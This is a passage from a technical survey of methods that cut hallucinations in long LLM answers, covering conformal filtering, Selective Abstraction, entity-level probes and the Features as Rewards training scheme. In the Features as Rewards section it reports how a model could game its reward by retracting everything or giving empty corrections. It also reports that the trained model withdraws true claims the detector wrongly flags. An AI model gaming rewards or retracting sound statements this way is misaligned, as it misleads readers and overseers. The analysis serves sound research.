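Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. About a quarter of its biographies had no false claims before filtering. The filter raised this to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, where each step counts as a claim, it raised the share by about as much and removed a tenth of the claims.

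GPT-4 described four different men named John Estes, and the filtered answer kept only the blues singer. Filtering also removed the date and place of birth from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept most of the details of his career.

The paper describes this as retaining the majority of the original output, but losing half is a heavy loss if most of the draft was right. In the FActScore repository, the two checkers scored 60% and 73% of the claims in GPT-4's biographies as supported. Even if every claim it kept was supported, a filter that kept half of the claims would remove a sixth of the supported ones at the 60% rate and nearly a third at the 73% rate.

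Later studies found larger losses:

| Answers | Target: answers with no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 biographies (Mohri and Hashimoto) | 80% | about 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, medical questions (Cherian and colleagues) | 90% | 24% |
| The same, with a tuned confidence score | 90% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B, eight topics (Rubashevskii and colleagues) | 80% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B, eight topics (Rubashevskii and colleagues) | 80% | 17% |

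The tuned score in the third row is a weighted mix of four existing scores. Cherian and colleagues chose the weights to keep as many claims as possible, so the extra 15 points are a gain in content with the same guarantee.

The last two rows come from Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They addressed a different problem, that one cut-off for all questions treats easy and hard topics alike. At an 80% target, 85.6% of Mistral's filtered answers about inventions had no false claims, but only 73.3% of those about landmarks did. Their method learns to estimate each question's safe cut-off from a numerical representation of its text. It divides the claims' scores by this estimate and then calibrates a single cut-off on the rescaled scores. The average distance from the 80% target across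 the eight topics fell from 3.6 points to 0.9.

The filter deleted about as much as before. The adaptive version kept 3.73 claims per Mistral answer instead of 3.66, and it removed 82.0% of the correct claims instead of 82.2%. The published shares allow a rough reconstruction of an average answer:

| | Draft | After the adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct claims | 19.1 | 3.4 |
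| Wrong claims | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Precision | 81% | 92% |
| F1@K, with K = 23.6 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Precision rises by 11 points, but the reader loses more than four in five of the correct claims. The split between correct and wrong claims assumes that the paper's score for a random filter, 0.189, is the share of wrong claims, as it should be for the measure used.

Correct claims are removed mainly because the confidence scores are weak. The best of the six scores that Rubashevskii and colleagues tested reached 0.36 for Mistral, on a scale where a perfect score gets 1 and a random one gets 0.19. A false claim with a high score in a calibration answer raises that answer's safe cut-off, and all the correct claims below it are removed too. A labelling error has the same effect when it marks a high-scoring correct claim as wrong. GPT-4o labelled the claims in this study, and when 40 of its labels were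 checked against human judgements, most of the disagreements were correct claims that it had marked as wrong.

### Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one

The theory behind conformal factuality covers any series of answers that become less and less specific, so it doesn't require deleting claims. Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate it with a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, which has true answers at several levels of detail, but in their experiments they only delete claims. Goren and colleagues tested making claims less specific with Selective Abstraction, a method that reduces the detail of a doubtful claim until the model is confident in it.

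The same model carries out every stage. It writes an answer, splits it into claims and rates how likely each one is to be true, from 0 to 100. For each claim below the user's threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions. The prompt's example for dates goes from "March 3, 1920" to "March 1920", "1920", "1920s" and "20th century". Each version should follow from the one before it. The model scores these versions, using the original claim's score as a starting point, and the method selects the most specific one above the threshold. If none is above it, the method drops the claim. The model then writes a new text using only the selected statements.

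Suppose a draft correctly gives Marie Curie's date of birth as 7 November 1867, and the model scores that claim at 80, "November 1867" at 85, "1867" at 95 and "the 1860s" at 98. With a threshold of 90 the answer gives the year as 1867, and with a threshold of 97 it gives only the 1860s. If the draft had given the date as 7 November 1868 and the corresponding claims had received the same scores, a threshold of 90 would give 1868, which is wrong. Making a claim less specific removes an error only if it drops the part that is wrong.

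The stages themselves seem to work. Of the 582 steps the team inspected by hand, 96.2% were less specific than the previous version and followed from it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, then compared about 24,000 selected statements with the final texts in three separate runs. By majority vote across the runs, 95.6% of the statements were preserved intact and only 46 were distorted.

Estimating confidence is the weaker step, as it was for deletion. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a correct claim received a higher confidence score than a wrong one in 74% of random pairs. The figure was 69% when the score was based on the probabilities of the claim's words. It was 35%, worse than chance, when the score was the probability the model gave to "True" after being asked whether the claim was true or false.

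### Measuring what is left

Because the supported-claim count treats vague and exact claims alike, Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. Let E be the set of all things of the same kind as the subject (all people, for Curie) and E_c the subset for which the claim would be true. The information in the claim is

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

A claim's information score is 0 if it is true of everyone and 1 if it is true of only one person. The scores use counts from Wikidata, which listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. So "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

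The paper gives no counts for dates, but round numbers show how the measure treats them. Suppose that Wikidata lists 100 people for each day of the 1860s and 2 million for the 19th century:

| Version of the claim | People who fit | Information | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| born on 7 November 1867 | 100 | 0.72 | 100% |
| born in November 1867 | 3,000 | 0.51 | 71% |
| born in 1867 | 36,500 | 0.36 | 50% |
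| born in the 1860s | 365,000 | 0.22 | 30% |
| born in the 19th century | 2,000,000 | 0.11 | 16% |

Reducing the date to a year halves the information, while deleting the claim loses all of it.

Coverage is the total information in the new answer's claims divided by the total in the draft's claims. Both totals include false claims, so an untouched draft full of errors has a coverage of 100%, and removing a false date lowers coverage as much as removing an equally specific true one. Coverage therefore measures how much detail remains, not factual recall.

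The counts are also rough. The Wikidata-based values differed by 0.135 on average from separate estimates that a GPT-6 Astra agent with web access made for 500 claims. That is about the gap between a year and a decade in the table, so the measure is more reliable over a whole answer than for a single claim.

The paper measures coverage alongside risk, which is the share of claims in the answer that the evidence doesn't support (1 minus factual precision). An agent that searches Wikipedia labels the claims. In a test on 500 hand-labelled claims, 92% of the claims the agent marked as supported were supported, and it found 90% of all the supported claims.

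A threshold of zero leaves the draft alone, and raising it usually lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve summarises the trade-off in one number:

AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

where R(φ) is the risk at coverage φ. A lower area means fewer errors for the same amount of retained detail. This is a much better test than precision alone, because a method can't improve its curve just by saying less.

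### Results on five models

The experiments used the 183 FActScore biography prompts and 76 open-ended questions from LongFact. The most direct comparison is with deletion based on the same confidence scores. These are the areas under the curve for biographies, multiplied by 100, with the percentage improvement for both sets:

| Model | Deletion | Selective Abstraction | Improvement, biographies | Improvement, LongFact |
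|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10.5% | 9.9% |

Abstraction beat deletion in all ten comparisons, and the confidence intervals for the improvements all exclude zero. The paper's headline figure, 35.61% for GPT-5.2, is a relative fall in the area, from 11.64 to 7.49. GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage improvement on biographies but the smallest absolute one, about 4 points, compared with about 16 for gpt-oss-120b. The same absolute improvement is a larger percentage for a model that had less risk to begin with.

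Abstraction kept its advantage over deletion when the team used word probabilities instead of the model's stated confidence. Both methods did worse with this score on gpt-oss-120b's biographies, but abstraction still reduced the area by 26.8%.

The ladder helps, but simply asking the model to rewrite each doubtful claim gives most of the benefit. One baseline does this by showing the model each doubtful claim with its score and asking for a safer version, without a ladder. Selective Abstraction improved on it by only 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on LongFact on average, and the two tied on gpt-oss-120b's biographies.

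The other baselines produce a single answer instead of a curve, so the team compared their risk with that of Selective Abstraction at the same coverage. These are the average gaps over the five models, in percentage points of risk:

| Baseline | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an answer as detailed as the model's certainty allows | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Sampling five answers and merging what they agree on | 16.2 | 26.1 |
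| Chain-of-Verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| One request to remove or soften doubtful claims | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| The same request, repeated four times | 19.5 | 18.5 |

Chain-of-Verification lost by 0.8 points (gpt-oss-120b on biographies) to 39.6 points (GPT-5.2 on LongFact). The single request did surprisingly well on LongFact, tying with Selective Abstraction for GPT-5.2 and beating it by 1.9 points for gpt-oss-20b. But its result depends on how the model interprets the instruction. Adding a threshold to the request, such as "less than 50% confident", produced no consistent trade-off between risk and coverage.

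On the ten biographies where the team measured both, making claims less specific reduced risk more than extra reasoning did. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its time from 109 to 231 seconds but reduced risk only from 80.9% to 79.3%. Selective Abstraction took 281 seconds and reduced risk to 64.2% while keeping 75.8% of the detail, though nearly two in three claims still lacked support.

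Goren and colleagues choose the threshold with a calibration set, as conformal factuality does. Their target is for the share of claims that end up wrong, which is easier to meet than a target for answers with no errors. The method can still meet its target by dropping claims altogether, since a dropped claim can't be wrong.

### Supported claims in four sample answers

The paper doesn't report how many claims are supported, but it gives the risk of several sample answers to two decimal places, which is enough to work out the counts. For instance, a risk of 69.77% fits 30 unsupported claims out of 43. Where several fractions fit, the table uses the one that matches the length of the text. Each cell gives the number of supported claims, the total, and the coverage in brackets.

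| Subject and model | Draft | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Cukor, gpt-oss-20b | 13 of 43 (100%) | 21 of 34 (68%) | 10 of 12 (18%) |
| Darrius Heyward-Bey, Qwen3 4B | 19 of 46 (100%) | 20 of 37 (74%) | 14 of 17 (28%) |
| Ice Bucket Challenge, Qwen3 30B | 24 of 53 (100%) | 26 of 40 (67%) | 23 of 31 (49%) |
| 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, gpt-oss-120b | 40 of 54 (100%) | 44 of 51 (83%) | 34 of 36 (47%) |

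All four answers have more supported claims than the draft at the lower threshold and fewer at the higher one. Deletion alone can't increase the number of supported claims. Four examples chosen for an appendix don't establish a pattern, and the splitter may have divided the new texts into claims differently. But the direction makes sense, because making claims slightly less specific turns some false ones into true ones, while a strict threshold starts to remove claims entirely.

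The texts about Cukor, a Hollywood director, show what the eight extra claims are like. Cukor was born in New York in July 1899 and died in January 1983. The draft says he was born on 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota. The first revision changes the date to "the 1890s", which is true, but keeps St. Paul. It also keeps a false date of death, 11 August 1993, because the model had assigned it high confidence. It changes an invented Ingrid Bergman film to "another film", which is true, since he directed her in *Gaslight*. The draft also says he directed *The Diary of Anne Frank* in 1959. The revision changes the year to the 1950s, but the claim is still false because someone else directed the film.

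The strictest version states that "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The evidence supports this claim, but the claim tells the reader almost nothing. The strictest version of the biography of Heyward-Bey, an American football player, still wrongly states that the Oakland Raiders selected him 14th in the 2009 draft, when they took him seventh. A high threshold removes doubtful details, so the remaining errors are the ones the model is most confident about.

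### Hedging a claim or a whole answer

"Around 1868" falls between abstraction and a hedge such as "probably". If "around" means within two years, "Curie was born around 1868" is true. With the counts assumed above, about 182,500 people fit that description, so its information is 0.26, compared with 0.36 for an exact year.

As with any hedge, whether the answer gets credit for this depends on whether the splitter keeps the word "around". If the splitter drops it, the claim is false again, yet coverage rises because an exact year carries more information. A method that made every exact date and number approximate could appear to fix many errors or none, depending on how the splitter treats one word. Goren and colleagues used splitting instructions that call for every piece of information in the text but don't mention hedges. "Probably born in 1868" is even harder to score, because there is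 no set of such people to count.

Cherian and colleagues instead tell the reader the probability that the whole answer contains no false claim. Their level-adaptive method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and lets this guaranteed probability vary from question to question. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a short paragraph about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering it to meet a 90% guarantee removed nearly everything, while filtering it to meet a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole paragraph.

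For the medical questions, these stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were accurate. For example, about 70% to 75% of the answers labelled with that range had no false claims. For biographies, where confidence scores were less reliable, the method aimed for 80% retention and had to allow up to three false claims per answer.

The label doesn't change the number of claims or supported claims, but it adds information about the risk of error that the draft lacked. Because the label applies to the whole answer, the reader of the vaccine advice learns that there is more than a one-in-three chance that something in it is wrong, but not which sentence to doubt.

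Marking individual claims would be more useful if the marks were reliable. If a score ranks a wrong claim above a correct one in about a quarter of pairs, many of the hedged claims would be correct. Readers might then discount true statements, and precision, the supported-claim count and coverage would not measure that loss. Cherian and colleagues tested whether their probabilities were accurate but not how readers respond to them, and Selective Abstraction does not show its scores to readers.

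### Whether a vaguer true claim is a gain

Replacing a wrong birth date with a supported but less specific claim, such as "born in the 1860s", adds accuracy as measured by the number of supported claims. It also keeps the reader from copying the wrong date into an essay or a form. Making the claim less specific leaves the reader with more than deleting it does, since a decade of birth is better than no birth date for most purposes.

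There is also a good case that making a claim less specific only removes content, because each version on the ladder follows from the one above it. A draft that says "born in 1868" already implies "born in the 1860s", but the scorer gives no credit for this because it counts a claim with one wrong detail as entirely unsupported. Replacing the year with the decade deletes only the wrong detail. On this view, the number of supported claims can rise without the answer gaining any true information, whereas correcting the year to 1867 would add some.

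When the original claim was true, abstraction only loses information. To weigh such losses against the gains, Goren and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol judges 100 pairs of answers without identifying which answer was the abstracted one. The judges could search the web and were asked to pick the answer more useful to the person who had asked. They preferred the abstracted answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human annotator agreed with the majority verdict on 25 of 30 pairs.

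The result reversed for the strongest model, GPT-5.2. The judges preferred its original answer in 12 of 20 pairs and the abstracted one in 3. In many of these cases the two answers were about equally correct, and the original was more specific. GPT-5.2 also had the paper's largest percentage improvement from abstraction over deletion, but that shows only that abstraction is the better way to cut, not that the answer needed cutting. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the pattern resembles the earlier finding about verifiers, where more accurate drafts had less to gain from repair and more to lose.

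In many of these cases, the better choice depends on how much harm an error does. In the Curie example, the model was 80% sure of the exact date and 95% sure of the year. If those figures are accurate and a wrong claim has no value but does no harm, the exact date has an expected information of 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.57 and the year 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.34, so the exact date is the better choice. It stays ahead until its chance of being right falls below about 47%. A threshold of 90 switches to the year much sooner. This makes sense only if a wrong claim also does harm, and in this example the harm has to be at least a little over twice the value of a correct exact date.

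## Retracting or correcting a claim when a detector fires

Selective Abstraction asks the model how confident it is once the draft is finished. A probe can pick up similar information while the model is still writing. This small classifier uses the numbers passing between the network's layers to estimate whether the current words are made up. Other researchers use probes to find directions for steering a model, but here the probe only flags possible fabrications. The system can then stop answering, or have the model withdraw the claim or try to replace it.

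### A detector for names, dates and figures

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag entities such as names, dates, places and citations. They chose entities over atomic claims because an entity has a definite position in the text, while a claim usually can't be extracted until the sentence ends.

To get training data, the team had language models write long answers to factual prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The team merged the last two labels, as VeriScore does. In 100 texts with planted errors, the labeller caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

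The simplest probe gives each token i a score between 0 and 1:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the list of numbers that a late layer of the model computes for the token, w and b are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning that an unsupported entity scored higher than a supported one in 87% of random pairs. Semantic entropy, an older method that samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. A stronger probe, trained together with small adapters inside the model, reached 0.90. With a cut-off that flags 10% of supported entities, the simple probe catches 65% of unsupported ones and the stronger probe catches 72%.

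The adapters also change what the model writes. When Obeso and colleagues trained them on Llama 3.1 8B without any constraint, GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's word choices raised this to 53%, with almost no loss in detection.

### Declining to answer

Obeso and colleagues tested one intervention, as a proof of concept. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, the system monitors each token's score, stops as soon as one exceeds a threshold, and replies that it doesn't know. These are the results at a threshold of 0.5, with right and wrong answers per 100 questions calculated from the published rates:

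| Model | Accuracy on attempted questions | Questions attempted | Right answers per 100 | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9% → 50.4% | 76.1% → 19.1% | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 18.6% → 37.6% | 29.5% → 7.6% | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1% → 23.2% | 59.8% → 9.2% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.5% → 11.3% | 79.4% → 11.2% | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |
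| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% → 48.8% | 10.1% → 2.2% | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |

Accuracy on attempted questions roughly doubles for every model, but every model answers fewer questions correctly. Llama 3.3 70B loses 83% of its wrong answers and 55% of its right ones, and the other models lose between 46% and 71% of their right answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the harmonic mean of accuracy on attempted questions and the share of all questions answered correctly falls from 0.24 to 0.16. This metric works like F1@K for single answers. Obeso and colleagues say the approach loses about half of the correct answers, which makes it impractical for users who expect helpful answers as well as accurate ones.

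Losing some right answers to avoid wrong ones still makes sense where a wrong answer does real harm. Llama 3.3 70B avoids about four wrong answers for each right one it loses.

The same rule would fail on long answers because a single alarm ends the whole text. If the detector flags 10% of supported entities and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 40 supported entities has only a 1.5% chance of avoiding a false alarm. Acting on each flagged claim separately discards much less correct content. In a draft with 40 supported and 10 unsupported entities, deleting everything the stronger probe flags would leave about 36 supported and 3 unsupported entities. Precision would rise from 80% to 93%, but F1@50 would rise only from 0.80 to 0.81.

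### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, act on single claims and try to get corrections out of the model as well as withdrawals. They work with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and use four probes, two to find false claims and two to grade the repairs. An answer goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a long answer.
2. A localisation probe marks where each entity or factual claim begins and ends, by predicting whether each token belongs with the one before it.
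3. A classification probe estimates the probability that the marked claim is false. Anything at 0.7 or above goes to the next step.
4. In a separate prompt, the model reads that a student wrote the text and that a grader doubts this claim. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation to match.
5. The system inserts a retraction or correction straight after the doubtful claim, and the model continues writing from there.

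One answer, for example, gave the names and jobs of the YouTuber PewDiePie's parents. The inserted text says that the model doesn't know anything about his parents' names and that the reader should check them. The false names stay on the page above it. (One sentence in the paper says that an intervention replaces the claim, but the appendix and the examples show added text.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, graded the untrained model's attempts to correct or retract false claims. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the retractions were sound. Retracting is easier because the model only has to identify what is doubtful.

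The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts to make them more likely. Paying Gemini to grade every attempt would have cost at least $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. The other two probes, trained to predict Gemini's grades from Gemma's internal state, graded the attempts for about $3,800. They ran on a frozen copy of the original model so that the trained model couldn't earn rewards by changing its internal state.

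A model trained this way could collect most of its reward by retracting everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore scale the reward for retractions down to 65% and subtract a penalty λ, which they update during training:

λ_new = λ_old + 0.2 × (r − 0.4)

Here r is the share of retractions among the model's recent attempts. When r exceeds 40%, λ rises and the reward for retracting falls, which pushes the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

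The reward also depends on whether the text is "substantive". The body of the paper describes this as staying on topic, but the appendix instructions are about specificity. Without this test, the model could replace a wrong university with a safe but empty correction, such as "she completed it elsewhere", and a probe that detects errors might well accept it. A retraction must name the part it withdraws, so taking back "the above claim" gets no reward. The original Gemma model judges whether the text is substantive, leaving its accuracy to the probe.

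A stricter version of the test requires a correction to be as specific as the original claim. For example, changing Marie Curie's year of birth to "the 1800s" fails. A correction that fails can still earn a reward of up to 0.65, roughly what the best retraction earns, so the training treats such an abstraction as no better than a good retraction. In the final evaluation, however, Gemini grades a claim as fixed if the new text resolves the error and adds no new one, even if the replacement is much vaguer.

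### How the 58% is calculated

The main result is that the trained model, run with the detector and the inserted text, is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Goodfire, the interpretability company where the team works, describes this as a 58% cut in the hallucination rate. The appendix defines it with a count of false claims per answer:

reduction = 1 − [G + A × (1 − s) − C × (f + r)] / G₀

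The original model makes G₀ false claims in an average answer, and the new system makes G. The detector catches C of the new system's false claims, and the model fixes a share f of those and properly retracts a share r. The detector also raises A false alarms per answer, and the model keeps the true claim in a share s of them. Each fix or proper retraction lowers the error count by one, and each true claim that the model changes or withdraws raises it by one.

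The test used 999 new prompts about people, medicine, law and published research. They ask for as many specific details as possible, so the original model makes about 64 claims per answer, 17.5 of them false. Averaged over three runs, the published figures give this breakdown:

| Stage | False claims left per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| After training, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
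| With interventions inserted, before counting their own effect | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting fixes, retractions and false alarms | 7.4 | 13 points |

Most of the gain comes from text that the model writes after an intervention. Once an answer contains a few interventions, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it, even when the interventions are poor. With the same detector, the untrained model resolved only 21% of the errors it was asked about, but inserting its attempts still cut false claims from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. In a single run, a model that learned by imitating graded examples got 33 of its 39 points of gain from this later text.

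Prasad and colleagues suggest that the inserted text teaches the model to be more cautious. If so, these 35 points involve no correction, since the false claims never appear. The question is what the model writes in their place:

| Per answer | Original model | Trained, nothing inserted | Trained, interventions inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 63.6 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| Judged false | 17.5 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
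| Not judged false | 46.0 | 47.6 | 49.5 |

The answers with inserted text contain about 7% fewer claims. The number of false claims fell by 58% and their share of all claims fell by 55%, so shortening explains very little of the reduction. The number of claims not judged false also rose by 3.5 per answer, a much better result than any deletion method achieved, which suggests that the model didn't just leave claims out.

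The last row doesn't prove that the number of supported claims rose, because it combines supported claims with those that the search could neither confirm nor refute. In the training data, an average answer had 42.4 supported claims and 7.5 unverifiable ones. Prasad and colleagues don't report this split for the test answers, so it's unclear whether the cautious model wrote more true statements or just more statements that are hard to check.

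The paper also doesn't report whether Gemini counted the claims in the inserted text. An answer contains about six insertions, and many are denials, such as "there's no known book by Valiant titled 'Machine learning'", which can count as supported claims. If Gemini counted them, they could account for the whole rise of 3.5. A count that excluded the inserted text would show whether they do.

The 10 points from training alone are easier to interpret because the answers contain no insertions and the number of claims hardly changed. Gemini preferred these answers to the original model's in 508 of 999 pairs, so they seem no worse in other respects. Unless the claims became harder to check, the model replaced nearly two false claims per answer with true ones.

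### Fixes, retractions and false alarms

The remaining 13 points are the direct effect of the interventions. An average answer with insertions contains 9.6 false claims, and the detector misses 4.2 of them. Of the 5.4 it catches, the model fixes 1.2, properly retracts 1.9 and mishandles the other 2.3. The detector also wrongly flags about 0.9 true claims per answer.

In the paper's terms, the fixes contribute about 7 points and the retractions 11, while the false alarms subtract 5. So only about 7 of the 58 points come from replacing a false claim with a true statement.

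Treating fixes and retractions as equal also hides a large change during training. After 60 steps, the model fixed about 3% of the caught errors and retracted 50%. After 360 steps, it fixed 17% and retracted 36%. The two shares add up to 53% and 52%, so by this measure a model that did almost nothing but withdraw claims was as good as the finished one. (These figures come from runs without insertions, and with one attempt per claim. The final system generates 32 attempts, takes the most common choice of action and keeps the attempt that the probe scores highest, which raises the share of fixes.)

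The paper reports how Gemini graded the interventions but not how many corrections and retractions the model attempted in the test, so it doesn't show how often a correction fails. The appendix prints 20 randomly chosen interventions, of which 12 read as corrections and eight as retractions, the same mix that the training aimed for. Gemini graded seven of the 12 corrections as fixed and four of the eight retractions as sound.

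Five of the seven fixes are vaguer than the claim they replace:

- An invented 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant becomes "a series of research papers in the 1980s". Gemini's own note names the famous one, "A Theory of the Learnable", but the answer doesn't.
- An invented traffic accident, given as an example of blood loss, becomes a general statement about bleeding and dehydration.
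- An invented 2010 study becomes "numerous studies".
- An invented perfumer becomes in-house teams and outside partners.
- An invented procedure in the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, becomes a summary of what the treaty does.

The other two replace the original claim with one of about the same detail. One of them replaces a false statement about how the sexes respond to unfair offers with a statement about what does affect the response. Seven examples are too few to estimate a share, but if the pattern holds, most of the 1.2 fixes per answer are abstractions. The team could use its existing judge to run the strict specificity test on every fix in the evaluation and count how many kept a comparable level of detail.

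Some of the failed interventions made the answer worse. Four of the eight retractions withdrew the wrong thing. A claim about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, contained made-up names, and the model doubted that the case existed. Another claim cited the wrong conference for the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, and the model said it didn't recognise the algorithm. In a third example, when correcting the title of a memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, the model said he had never published a book, though he has published several. The formula counts each of these as one unresolved error, as if the model had done nothing.

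About 85% of the detector's alarms are justified, whereas most of the flags from the document verifiers in the previous section were mistaken. The detector flags only about 2% of the claims that Gemini didn't judge false. High precision is easier to reach here than it was for the cardiology verifier, though, because more than a quarter of the original model's claims are false.

When the detector wrongly flags a true claim, the trained model almost never keeps it. Before training, the model kept the claim in 29% to 44% of these cases. The reward scheme probably explains the change, because maintaining a claim earns no reward even if the claim is true, and the probes that grade repairs had only been exposed to attempts on false claims. In one case, the answer explained contract law with a hypothetical sculptor called Moreau who refuses to finish a statue, and the model interrupted the example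 with a statement that no such sculptor existed.

In about 3% of answers, the interruptions derail the whole answer. An answer about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* began with a sound correction, but the model later inserted a statement that it didn't know of any such case. From then on, it kept describing the case and retracting what it had said.

Gemini assigned all these grades and also produced the labels for training the probes. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand but doesn't report how often its judgments matched Gemini's. An agreement rate would show how far to trust the gain from fixes, which is one claim per answer.

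### How to count a retraction

A retraction doesn't add to the supported claims, because the reader learns that something is doubtful but not what is true. Its effect on precision depends on how the scorer handles it. If the splitter extracts the original claim without the retraction that follows, the claim still counts as an error. If the scorer drops withdrawn claims, retracting a claim has the same effect on the scores as deleting it.

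The draft from the first section has 20 claims, 15 of them supported. Suppose a detector flags three of the five errors and one true claim. The model could retract all four claims, or it could correct the three errors and turn the true claim into a false one.

| | Draft | Four retractions | Four changed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims still standing, N | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Supported claims, S | 15 | 14 | 17 |
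| Unsupported claims | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Precision, P | 75% | 87.5% | 85% |
| F1@20 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Reduction by the *Features as Rewards* formula | | 40% | 40% |

Precision is higher for the retractions, the reduction formula scores the two versions equally, and only S and F1@20 are higher for the corrections. The formula suits its purpose, which is to measure how many false claims the reader could still believe, and a sound retraction removes one. Unlike precision, it also penalises true claims lost to false alarms. But it doesn't count facts gained, so S is needed as well.

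The precision of a model's retractions is the share that hit a wrong answer, and their recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025) reports both for three small models without intervention, using wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong when asked separately. Precision was 77% to 99%, but recall ranged from only 1.5% (Olmo 2 7B on questions about celebrities) to about 26% (Llama 3.1 8B on questions built from Wikidata). These models rarely retract a true answer, but they also fail to retract most of the mistakes they can recognise.

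The detector in *Features as Rewards* is meant partly to prompt retractions that the model wouldn't make alone. Even so, the system properly retracts only about 20% of the false claims in its answers and fixes another 12%. The rest stay uncorrected, and readers who see some claims retracted may assume the model has checked them all.

Even where the counts agree, a retraction differs from a deletion because it shows the reader which detail to look up, while a deleted claim leaves no trace. It does this more precisely than a probability attached to the whole answer, as in the method of Cherian and colleagues. But the false claim stays in the text, where readers may remember it or copy it without the retraction that follows. Prasad and colleagues asked Gemini to compare answers only for the version with nothing inserted. A comparison using the interrupted answers, preferably with human readers,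 would show whether an answer that retracts about six of its own claims is more useful than the one it replaces.

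## Steering the model and reweighting its word choices

A retraction leaves the false claim in the text because the detector catches it only after the model has written it. Some methods intervene before the model writes the claim, either by shifting the network's activations or by changing the scores that decide the next token. They delete nothing, so there is no draft to compare with the final answer. Researchers instead compare it with the model's ordinary answer to the same prompt, usually from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

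### Three ways to act before a claim exists

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues published in 2023, is an early form of activation steering. Probes trained on true and false statements find directions along which the model's internal values differ between the two. While the model writes, ITI shifts those values slightly in the "truthful" direction without changing the model's weights.

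DoLa, a 2023 method by Chuang and colleagues, compares an early layer's predictions with the last layer's, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. Suppose an early layer gives "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 20% as the capital of Australia, and the last layer gives them 45% and 40%. Greedy decoding picks Sydney, but DoLa picks Canberra because its probability doubled between the layers while Sydney's fell.

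The third method looks for agreement between several answers by the same model. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, describe these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, up to 16 in the experiments, with some randomness in its word choices.
2. For each answer, a new prompt contains the question, that answer and the question again.
3. The model processes all these prompts side by side. At each step it adds up the log-probabilities that the prompts give to each candidate token, and the token with the highest total goes into the final answer.

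In symbols, the next token is

argmax over v of Σ_j log p(v | question, answer j, question, text so far)

Suppose three of four sampled answers date Marie Curie's birth to 1867 and one to 1868. Each prompt containing "1867" might give that year a probability of 80% and 1868 a probability of 10%, while the prompt containing "1868" gives 20% to 1867 and 70% to 1868. The log probabilities across the four prompts add up to −2.3 for 1867 and −7.3 for 1868, so the final answer has the right year even if the greedy answer had the wrong one. But the method has no outside source of facts, so it will choose 1868 if most of the samples say 1868.

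### TruthfulQA and its two scores

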